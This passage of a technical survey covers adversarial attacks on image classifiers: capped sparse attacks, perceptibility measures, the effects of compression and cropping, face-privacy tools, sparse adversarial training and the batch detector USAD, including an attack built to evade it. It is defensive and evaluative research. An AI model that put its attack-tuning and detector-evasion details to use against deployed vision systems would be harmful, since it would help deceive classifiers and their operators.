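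The choice of attack mattered as much as the cap. FMN-L1 without a cap had a lower LPIPS and succeeded more often than APGD-L1 with one. FMN-L1 searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, while APGD-L1 keeps raising the loss within its budget even after the model misclassifies it. Comparing a sparse attack of one kind with a whole-image attack of the other would partly measure this difference in objectives.

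All these scores are low. For comparison, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an LPIPS of 0.006 for saving an image again as a high-quality JPEG, 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.067 for a whole-image attack capped at 8/255. Most of the L1 perturbations already scored close to the JPEG or below it, so the cap may have improved images that were already almost unchanged according to LPIPS.

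However, LPIPS averages over the whole picture, so an image with a few bright dots can still score well. Without a cap, APGD-L1's largest change to any coordinate had a median of about 117 steps on ResNet-50 when its total change matched the capped version's. A low average is weak evidence that nobody would see such a change. Shirian and colleagues did not test people, and they say their scores do not establish that the changes are imperceptible.

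### Does the cap only seem cheap?

Shirian and colleagues tested whether capped attacks have lower peaks only because they make a smaller total change. For each image on which a capped attack had succeeded, they reran the uncapped attack with the L1 total of the capped perturbation as its budget. The differences remained, as the medians for APGD-L1 show.

| Model | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
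|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 78/255 | 90 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | 117/255 | 1,770 | 215 |

Among images that the capped attack had already fooled, the uncapped attack fooled 99.3% of those from CIFAR-10 and 97.0% of those from ImageNet. For most of these images, an attacker can therefore either spread out or concentrate the same total change. The test excluded images that the capped attack didn't fool, so it doesn't measure how many of those need concentrated changes.

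The attacker has to stay within the cap during the search. As described earlier, clipping the finished perturbations instead lowered the attack's success rate by up to 88 percentage points.

The uncapped attacks may also have been weak, which would make the capped ones look good by comparison. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap but on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many perturbations that work. The success rate with a cap of 4/255 is 106% of the uncapped rate, but only about 85% of the 78.8% rate.

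Running the attack five times instead of once halved a similar gap on ResNet-50. On 700 images, a single run of APGD-L1 succeeded on 88.7% without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. Taking the highest-loss result from five runs for each image raised the rates to 92.4% and 94.4%.

On CIFAR-10, giving the attacks more restarts or steps did not change the main result. With five restarts instead of one, APGD-L1 succeeded 98.1% of the time without a cap and 93.9% with a cap of 16/255, so the capped attack succeeded 95.8% as often as the uncapped one. For FMN-L1 with 500 steps instead of 100, that ratio was 96.3%. The uncapped attacks were also reasonably strong. On 1,000 images, APGD-L1 succeeded 96.2% of the time and FMN-L1 95.7%, compared with 98.5% for the L1 version of AutoAttack.

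### Models that still require large changes

The results were much less consistent on four models trained to resist attacks. Shirian and colleagues tested APGD-L1 and SLIDE on each and again looked for the tightest cap that kept 95% of the uncapped success rate.

| Model | Trained to resist | Tightest cap, APGD-L1 | Tightest cap, SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | L1 attacks | 32/255 | 64/255 |
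| PreAct ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| XCiT-S12, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity attacks | None | 64/255 |
| XCiT-S12, ImageNet | L-infinity attacks | None | 4/255 |

"None" means that even a cap of 64/255 reduced APGD-L1's success by more than 5%. This makes sense for a model trained against L-infinity attacks, because that training teaches it to withstand small changes to every coordinate but not large changes to a few. Croce and Hein's 2019 tests, described earlier, showed the same pattern.

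The low cap for SLIDE on ImageNet is less meaningful because SLIDE succeeded on only 6% of images, compared with 21% for APGD-L1. A cap could not lower such a small success rate by much. Success rates on the two PreAct networks were also low, between 8% and 13%.

### Norms between L1 and L2

A cap limits the largest changes directly. An attacker can also spread a perturbation by raising the norm's p from 1 to 2, which gradually makes the changes more even. By the formula given earlier, a coordinate with twice the gradient of another receives about ten times the change when p is 1.3, four times when it is 1.5, and twice when it is 2.

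Duhme and colleagues tested Lp norms with p from 1 to 2, in steps of 0.05, on nine networks and four image collections. The same budget means something different under each norm, so for each network, collection and norm, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original value. If a model classified 90% of images correctly, they chose budgets that lowered this to 30%.

They measured sparsity with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure. For smoothness, they blurred the perturbation and measured how much it changed:

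smoothness(δ) = −∫ e^(−α) · |C_α(δ) − δ| dα

Here C_α(δ) is the perturbation after blurring with strength α, and the factor e^(−α) gives strong blurring less weight. Blurring hardly affects gradual changes but destroys isolated dots, so dots score lower. Two of the measures use different kinds of blurring, and a third is based on how well each pixel's value can be predicted from its neighbours.

Smoothness rose with p but levelled off at around p = 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The L1 norm (p = 1) did not produce the sparsest perturbations, although in theory it should. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference in algorithms, since they used APGD-L1 at p = 1 and a Frank-Wolfe method for all other values.

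To find the best compromise, they rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p whose lowest score was highest. For example, scores of 0.7 for sparsity and 0.8 for smoothness would beat scores of 0.9 and 0.4. The best values were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. They clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks but varied more for transformers, where they were often 1.4 to 1.5. For one transformer, Swin-T v2, the average was 1.3 after ordinary training and 1.7 after adversarial training.

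Adversarial training also made the attacks much less sparse. With p close to 1, attacks on the adversarially trained models had to change almost the whole image to reduce accuracy to a third. These models were trained on attacks with p chosen at random between 1 and 2, so the training included both concentrated and spread-out changes.

Matching the attacks by accuracy makes this a fairer test than giving every norm the same budget, but sparsity and smoothness are only indirectly related to visibility. Doubling a perturbation doubles how much blurring changes it, so the smoothness score partly measures size. Both measures also ignore the underlying image, so the same noise gets the same score on gravel as on a clear sky. Like Shirian and colleagues, Duhme and colleagues did not test human viewers or attacks that use visibility maps. Their result supports avoiding the extremes of p = 1 and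 p = 2, but it does not show that attacks with p around 1.4 are the hardest to see.

### Which attack changes the fewest pixels?

Sparse attacks succeed much more often at the same level of visibility, since changing 50 pixels fools a standard ImageNet model almost every time. Grouping the changed pixels can reduce the number needed, at least in some tasks.

*CaptionFool* (2026) attacked an image-captioning model using a single perturbation that had to work on unseen images. Changing seven square patches, 1.2% of the image, reliably produced the attacker's chosen caption. Changes to scattered pixels had to cover 25% to 35% of the image for similar success. This result may not apply to attacks on classifiers, where the attacker can often fit the perturbation to one image and accept any wrong class.

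### Which attack makes the smallest total change?

The answer depends on which norm is used to measure visibility. The ResNet-50 results allow a rough comparison, because the L2 norm equals the L1 norm divided by the square root of the effective support. The table assumes that both attacks use the full budget of 20, and it uses the median effective support and largest change from the matched test. For comparison, the first row shows the smallest perturbation that changes every value in an 8-bit image, which is one step per coordinate. The table includes the 3-norm because it came closest to matching human thresholds in the experiment by Sen and colleagues. In the last two rows, these figures give only a range for the 3-norm.

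| Perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour image | L1 | L2 | L3 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate, one step | 590 | 1.52 | 0.21 | 1/255 |
| APGD-L1, cap of 4/255 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.15 | 4/255 |
| APGD-L1, no cap | 20 | 1.36 | 0.56 to 0.95 | 117/255 |

The capped perturbation has the smallest L2 and L3 norms and ties for the smallest L1 norm. By these norms, changing about 1% of the coordinates faintly can therefore be a smaller change than changing a few coordinates a lot or making the faintest change to all of them. GreedyFool, described earlier, produced a similar result with its tightest cap.

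This is still only an estimate from medians, and the first row does not describe an actual attack with a known success rate. The estimate also leaves out where the changes fall, which a visibility map would include.

### Which attack is the hardest to see?

Dai and colleagues compared several weighted whole-image attacks at the same success rate, about 63%. They built the attacks on ViT-B/16 and tested them on several models. They also modified two strong attacks that don't use a map, OPS and MDCSMEF, by adding a penalty on the largest change. NIQE estimates how natural a picture looks without comparing it to the original, and a lower score is better.

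| Attack | How it tries to hide the change | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | Just-noticeable-difference map | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | Smoothing | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | Importance maps from several models | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with penalty | Penalty on the largest change | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with penalty | Penalty on the largest change | 0.042 | 4.83 |

The attack with a visibility map did worst, but the map may not be the reason. OPS is a much stronger attack, so it can reach 63% success with a smaller perturbation. To isolate the map's effect, researchers would have to compare OPS with and without it.

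The penalty itself has been tested this way. After each step, the algorithm reduces the largest changes, which seems to leave fewer coordinates at the cap. At a cap of 16/255, adding the penalty to MI-FGSM, an iterated FGSM with momentum, lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and raised success slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. So whole-image attacks can also make unnecessarily large changes, as uncapped L1 attacks do.

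A penalty on the L1 norm, which favours sparser changes, gave an LPIPS of 0.241 and a success rate of 42.4%. Its LPIPS was worse than that of the penalty on the largest change, but its NIQE was better, at 7.68 compared with 10.36. LPIPS uses the original image and NIQE does not, so a comparison between sparse and spread-out changes can depend on which type of measure is used.

Shirian and Vadaei provide the most direct comparison between a weighted whole-image attack and an L1 attack. They gave both the same budget and caps, but the weights were based on importance to the model, not visibility. APGD-L1 succeeded 1.5 to 1.9 times as often as the weighted attack on all three models they tested. FMN-L1 also succeeded more often on the two CIFAR models (22.9% against 18.0% and 43.2% against 32.5%), but much less often on ImageNet (16.5% against 36.0%). The result therefore depends on the search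 algorithm as well as the kind of attack.

The budget in that test was so large that even the L1 attacks had to change a large part of the image to use it all. Shirian and Vadaei also left APGD-L1 and FMN-L1 out of their similarity scores, so the more successful attack may have been easier to see. In their own method, the importance reward that worsened LPIPS on ImageNet also reduced effective support from about 82% of the image's pixels to 56%.

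Automatic measures can also disagree about which of two sparse attacks is less visible. *XSPA* (2026) compared an attack on an X-shaped set of pixels with one on the most important pixels, using the same budget and 300 images. The X-shaped attack scored better on SSIM (0.973 against 0.961) and LPIPS (0.065 against 0.086), but the other attack had a better PSNR and a smaller average change. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that norms and image-quality measures are poorly suited to judging such subtle changes because they were designed mainly for traditional distortions.

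## How do file formats, defences and detectors affect the comparison?

Most of the success rates in the previous section are for images that reach the classifier exactly as the attack left them. In practice, someone may save, compress or resize the image first, and the developers may have trained the model to resist attacks or may run software to detect them. These steps affect faint changes spread across the image differently from changes concentrated in a few pixels.

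### Rounding to 8 bits

An 8-bit file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a value from 100 to 100.4, the file stores 100 and the change disappears, while a rise of 0.6 is rounded up to a full step. An equal change to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image therefore disappears if its L2 norm is below 0.76 (with values scaled from 0 to 1), because each value moves by less than half a step. A sparse attack that moves a value by 100.4 steps loses only 0.4% of that change.

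Rounding matters most for weighted attacks on flat images. Suppose a visibility map allows changes of 0.4 steps at flat pixels and 8 at textured ones, and the attack uses both limits in full. Rounding erases the 0.4-step changes, which make up 5% of the total change in a photograph that is half textured, but 49% in a cartoon that is 5% textured.

### JPEG, resizing and median filters

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds the amounts of the 64 wave patterns in each 8 × 8 block instead of the pixel values. It uses larger steps for finer patterns, which people see less easily. With the usual brightness table at quality 85, the step is 5 for uniform brightness and 30 for the finest pattern, so in a flat block any amount of the finest pattern below 15 becomes 0. Random noise that changes each pixel value by 2 adds only about 2 to each pattern, so rounding removes most of it. Raising a single pixel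 by 128 adds about 16 to a typical pattern, and much of that change remains.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the nine values in the 3 × 3 block around it. It removes a lone dot completely, because the dot's value is the highest or lowest in the block and so is never the median. The table shows how each process affects three kinds of change to a flat grey area.

| Change | 3 × 3 median filter | Averaging down to half the width and height | JPEG at quality 85 |
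|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel rises by 128 | Disappears | Becomes a rise of 32 | Becomes weaker and blurred |
| A random half of the pixels rise by 2, the rest fall by 2 | Size stays at 2, but 36% of pixels switch direction | Typical size falls to 1 | Mostly disappears |
| Every pixel rises by 2 | Stays the same | Stays the same | Hardly changes |

If all gradient entries have the same size, median-filtered noise keeps only about 27% of its linear effect on the loss. A patch of one solid colour loses only its four corner pixels. Median filters therefore damage isolated dots most, and JPEG damages faint, fine noise most. The outcome is less predictable in textured areas, because rounding can enlarge a small change that pushes a value over a rounding boundary.

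Making a sparse perturbation less visible also makes it more vulnerable to compression. Changing one pixel by 13 intensity steps adds less than 2 to the strength of a typical wave pattern that JPEG uses to encode the image, so compression affects the change much as it would faint noise. The effect was large in tests of a face-privacy tool.

### SEAL, a sparse tool for protecting photographs

Face-privacy tools add adversarial perturbations to people's own photographs. Some try to stop face-recognition systems from identifying the person. Others interfere with image generators that someone could train on a few photographs to produce fake pictures of that person. *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) introduced SEAL, a tool of the second kind. SEAL changes 5% of the pixels, or 13,107 in a 512 × 512 photograph, by at most 0.05 (about 13 steps).

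SEAL uses a mask adapted from Sparse-PGD to choose which pixels to change. The generator's encoder compresses each photograph into a set of numbers, each with a mean and a variance. SEAL maximises the total variance, so the generator has a less reliable description of the face to learn from.

A separate penalty keeps changed pixels from crowding together where people look. It weights the eyes at 1.0, the nose and mouth at 0.9, skin at 0.8 and hair at 0.02. For each 7 × 7 window, it multiplies the share of changed pixels by the weight at the centre, and the penalty applies if the result is above 0.15. Around the eyes, it applies once about eight of the 49 pixels have changed.

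Yang and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on protected photographs of 50 people from the VGGFace2 collection. They then measured how similar the generated faces were to the real people, with lower similarity meaning better protection. The table compares SEAL with three earlier tools.

| Tool | Where it makes changes | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
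| No protection | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.67 |
| Mist | Whole image | 28.6 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Whole image | 34.5 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| MYOPIA | Whole image, guided by just noticeable differences | 34.4 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| SEAL | 5% of pixels | 41.1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a sparse method and a whole-image method that uses a visibility map, and the sparse method did better on every measure. But the tools also differ in what they are designed to disrupt, and SEAL's objective could account for much of its advantage. When Yang and colleagues kept SEAL's sparse mask but changed the objective, similarity rose from 0.07 to 0.25 or 0.37 in a smaller test. PSNR also favours sparse changes, because changing 5% of pixels instead of all of them, by the same amount, raises it by 13 decibels.

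The choice of pixels clearly matters, since similarity was 0.07 when SEAL changed a selected 5% of pixels but 0.68 when it changed a random 5%. The number of pixels matters too. With selected pixels, similarity was 0.62 when SEAL changed 2% and 0.28 when it changed 4%.

However, ordinary image processing removed nearly all of the protection. The table shows results on VGGFace2 for a smaller group of people.

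| Processing after protection | Identity similarity | Generated images with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 89% |
| Slight random noise | 0.13 | 92% |
| JPEG at quality 85 | 0.66 | 3% |
| Slight blur | 0.67 | 8% |
| Halving the size and enlarging again | 0.67 | 8% |
| Cropping to 90% and enlarging | 0.64 | 7% |

After JPEG compression, the generator reproduced the person about as well as if the photographs had never been protected. Slight noise did little to weaken the protection because it adds to the perturbation without smoothing it away. The test covered only two versions of SEAL, both sparse, so it doesn't show whether a whole-image perturbation would have survived better.

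### What a face crop removes

Face-recognition systems usually find the face, rotate and scale it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions, and crop out the rest. Many tests of privacy tools instead shrink the whole photograph to the size the recogniser expects. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* scored the same 1,000 protected photographs both ways, counting protection as successful if the recogniser no longer matched the protected photograph to the original.

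| Perturbation | Protection, whole photograph | Protection, realistic crop | Share of protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, same cap everywhere | 54.8% | 24.4% | 56% |
| Allocation focused on the face | 92.9% | 86.0% | 7% |

The crop covered 60.7% of the photograph on average. It contained about 97% of the face-focused perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared changes) and about 63% of MI-FGSM's. But cropping alone reduced protection by only 0.4 percentage points for the face-focused attack and 4.7 for MI-FGSM. Resampling the face to a new size and position reduced it by 9.5 and 26.6 points, respectively.

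Both the location and the fineness of the changes matter. In a test with one search algorithm and the same average limit, concentrating larger changes on the face reduced the total loss from 21.7 points to 6.9. Making the changes coarser but spreading them evenly reduced it to 9.8, and combining coarser changes with the focus on the face reduced it to 4.2. The face-weighted versions could change individual pixels by up to twice as much, so some of their advantage may come from that.

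On three newer recognisers, the realistic crop reduced MI-FGSM's protection from 40.9% to 1.9% and the face-focused attack's protection from 75.5% to 35.1%. Designing the perturbation for the crop largely solved the problem on the original recognisers, raising MI-FGSM's protection under the crop from 24.4% to 74.6%.

Putting the changes on the face makes them more likely to survive but also puts them where people look. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaceCloak, which makes this trade-off. It creates one mask for all of a person's photographs and allows larger changes at the eyes, nose and mouth, as well as in fine texture. In tests on six recognisers, it prevented a correct first match 85% to 88% of the time on average, compared with 77% to 82% for the best earlier tools that make one mask per person.

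SEAL moves changes away from the same features. Removing its crowding penalty improved protection, lowering identity similarity from 0.07 to 0.02, but raised LPIPS within the face from 0.03 to 0.05.

### Training against one kind of change

Zhong and Liu used Sparse-PGD for adversarial training in two ways. The first, sAT, trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels. The second, sTRADES, trains it to classify the original image correctly and give similar outputs for the original and attacked versions.

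Both run Sparse-PGD for only 20 iterations per training step and let it change more pixels than the later tests allow. They randomly choose the projected or unprojected version for each batch, which exposes the model to both versions without doubling the computation.

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that models classified correctly after attacks on 20 pixels. The fourth column comes from the November 2026 tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, and counts an image as correct only if the model still classified it correctly under both Zhong and Liu's ensemble and gradient-guided random search (GRS). The two columns cover partly different sets of models.

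| Training | No attack | Ensemble | Ensemble and GRS, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | Not tested with 20 pixels |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 85% to 92% | 5% to 7% | 3% to 7% |
| Against L2 attacks | 90% to 95% | 5% to 14% | 4% to 11% |
| Against L1 attacks | 76% to 81% | 17% | Not tested |
| Sparse, sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 31.9% |
| Sparse, sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% | 56.3% |

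Training against faint changes to the whole image gave little protection from strong changes to 20 pixels. Training against L1 attacks helped more, probably because these attacks tend to produce fairly sparse changes. sTRADES was by far the most resistant and lost only about four percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

Sparse training can also work on larger images. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, attacks on 200 pixels fooled an ordinary model on every image it had classified correctly, while a model trained with sAT still classified 61.2% correctly.

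The attack used in training has to be strong. Zhong and Liu trained another model with PGD₀, the simpler sparse attack by Croce and Hein. The model classified 61.1% of images correctly under PGD₀, but only 4.5% under the ensemble. As with models trained on FGSM, a test that used only the training attack would have missed this weakness.

Resistance to changes in scattered pixels also carries over only partly to changes within a region. The next table compares CIFAR-10 models trained with sTRADES on scattered pixels to models trained on the shape used in the test.

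| Shape of the attack | Ordinary training | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 1.0% | 53.9% | 77.3% |
| Two 3 × 3 patches | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| One 5 × 5 patch | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |

Each of these attacks can change 18 to 32 pixels, about as many as the scattered attacks do, so the arrangement of the pixels matters as well as their number.

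### Why resistance under one norm does not carry over

A cap of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, but each by at most eight steps, so images used in adversarial training under this cap never contain a larger change. An attack on 20 pixels changes at most 60 coordinates but can move each by up to 255 steps. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, its perturbation can have an L2 norm of up to 7.7, compared with at most 1.7 for the capped attack.

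Even among linear models, the one that better resists changes to a few coordinates can be worse at resisting small changes to all of them. Suppose the correct class leads by 1, and each coordinate can change by at most 1. Model A has 100 coordinates with a weight of 0.1 each. An attacker has to change at least ten of them to remove the lead, but can also do it by changing all 100 by 0.1. Model B has a weight of 2 on one coordinate and ignores the rest. An attacker can remove its lead by changing that coordinate alone, but has to change it by 0.5.

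Model B therefore withstands a change five times as large when it is spread over every coordinate, while an attacker must change ten times as many coordinates to fool Model A. A small total of absolute weights helps a model resist L-infinity attacks, even if most of that total is on one coordinate, but resisting sparse attacks requires that no small group of coordinates has too much influence.

Deep networks are not linear, and the two goals do not always conflict. Models trained against L-infinity attacks did slightly better against 20-pixel attacks than ordinary models. But the earlier results for capped L1 attacks, and for Croce and Hein's visible and hidden sparse attacks, show that resistance to one kind of attack often gives poor protection against another. Training against several kinds of attack, as Tong and colleagues did with different caps for foreground and background, broadens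 the protection but does not guarantee that it covers an untested kind.

### Detecting attacks with software

A detector tries to recognise attacked images so that a system can reject them or send them to a person. The detector in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a whole batch of images at once instead of judging each separately. It compares the batch with a set of clean images, using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

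The detector combines two measurements. The first compares how spread out the features are in the batch and in a set of clean images. Spread is one minus the average similarity between pairs, so if the average is 0.6 for the clean images and 0.3 for the batch, their spreads are 0.4 and 0.7, and the squared difference is 0.09. The second measurement adds slight random noise to each image many times and records how much its features vary. Attacked images often lie close to the boundary between two classes, so their features tend to be less stable.

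To test whether the combined difference is unusually large, USAD pools the two groups of images and splits them at random many times. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%. The table shows how often it detected batches of 50 successfully attacked CIFAR-10 images.

| Kind of attack | Size of the change | Batches detected |
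|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 1/255 | 66% |
| L-infinity, PGD | 2/255 | 93% |
| L-infinity, PGD | 3/255 or more | 100% |
| L2, PGD | About 64/255 | Over 95% |
| L1, APGD-L1 | Budget of 10 | Slightly below 100% |
| L1, APGD-L1 | Budget of 20 or 30 | 100% |
| L0, Sparse-PGD | 10 to 100 pixels | 100% |

USAD missed a third of the batches with the faintest PGD noise but none with ten strongly changed pixels per image. It detected only 30% of AutoAttack batches when each pixel could change by at most 1/255. Very faint changes to the whole image may therefore be harder for USAD to detect than changes to a few pixels. However, the comparison is incomplete because it includes only successful attacks and doesn't show how often each attack failed.

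Of the two measurements, feature spread alone detected 98% of batches from L1 attacks with a budget of 10, while sensitivity to noise detected only 23%. For PGD with a cap of 4/255, USAD detected every batch of ten images. When Zhou and colleagues designed an attack to avoid the detector as well as fool the classifier, detection fell to 82% for batches of ten but was almost 100% for batches of 20.

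Detection is much harder when fewer of the images in a batch are attacked. USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time when 40% of the 50 images were attacked, but only 35% of the time when 20% were. It can also raise false alarms if the clean images in a batch are unlike the reference set, for example because they come from a different camera.

### Software detectors and human viewers

The software detector USAD measures how a change affects the classifier's features, so it can detect noise that nobody would see. A person needs only one photograph to spot a bright dot in a clear sky, but USAD needs a batch. A detection rate therefore doesn't show whether people can see an attack.

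In Liu and colleagues' study, students who saw the images beside the originals detected 62% of noise-based evasion attacks, which were usually capped at 8/255. USAD detected every CIFAR-10 batch at that strength without access to the originals, but its task was easier because it could combine evidence from the 50 images in each batch.

Friends who look at a photograph may dislike visible noise that a face-privacy tool adds to the face, even if it protects the person well. A company that collects photographs may never look at them, but it could use software to find and discard the protected ones.
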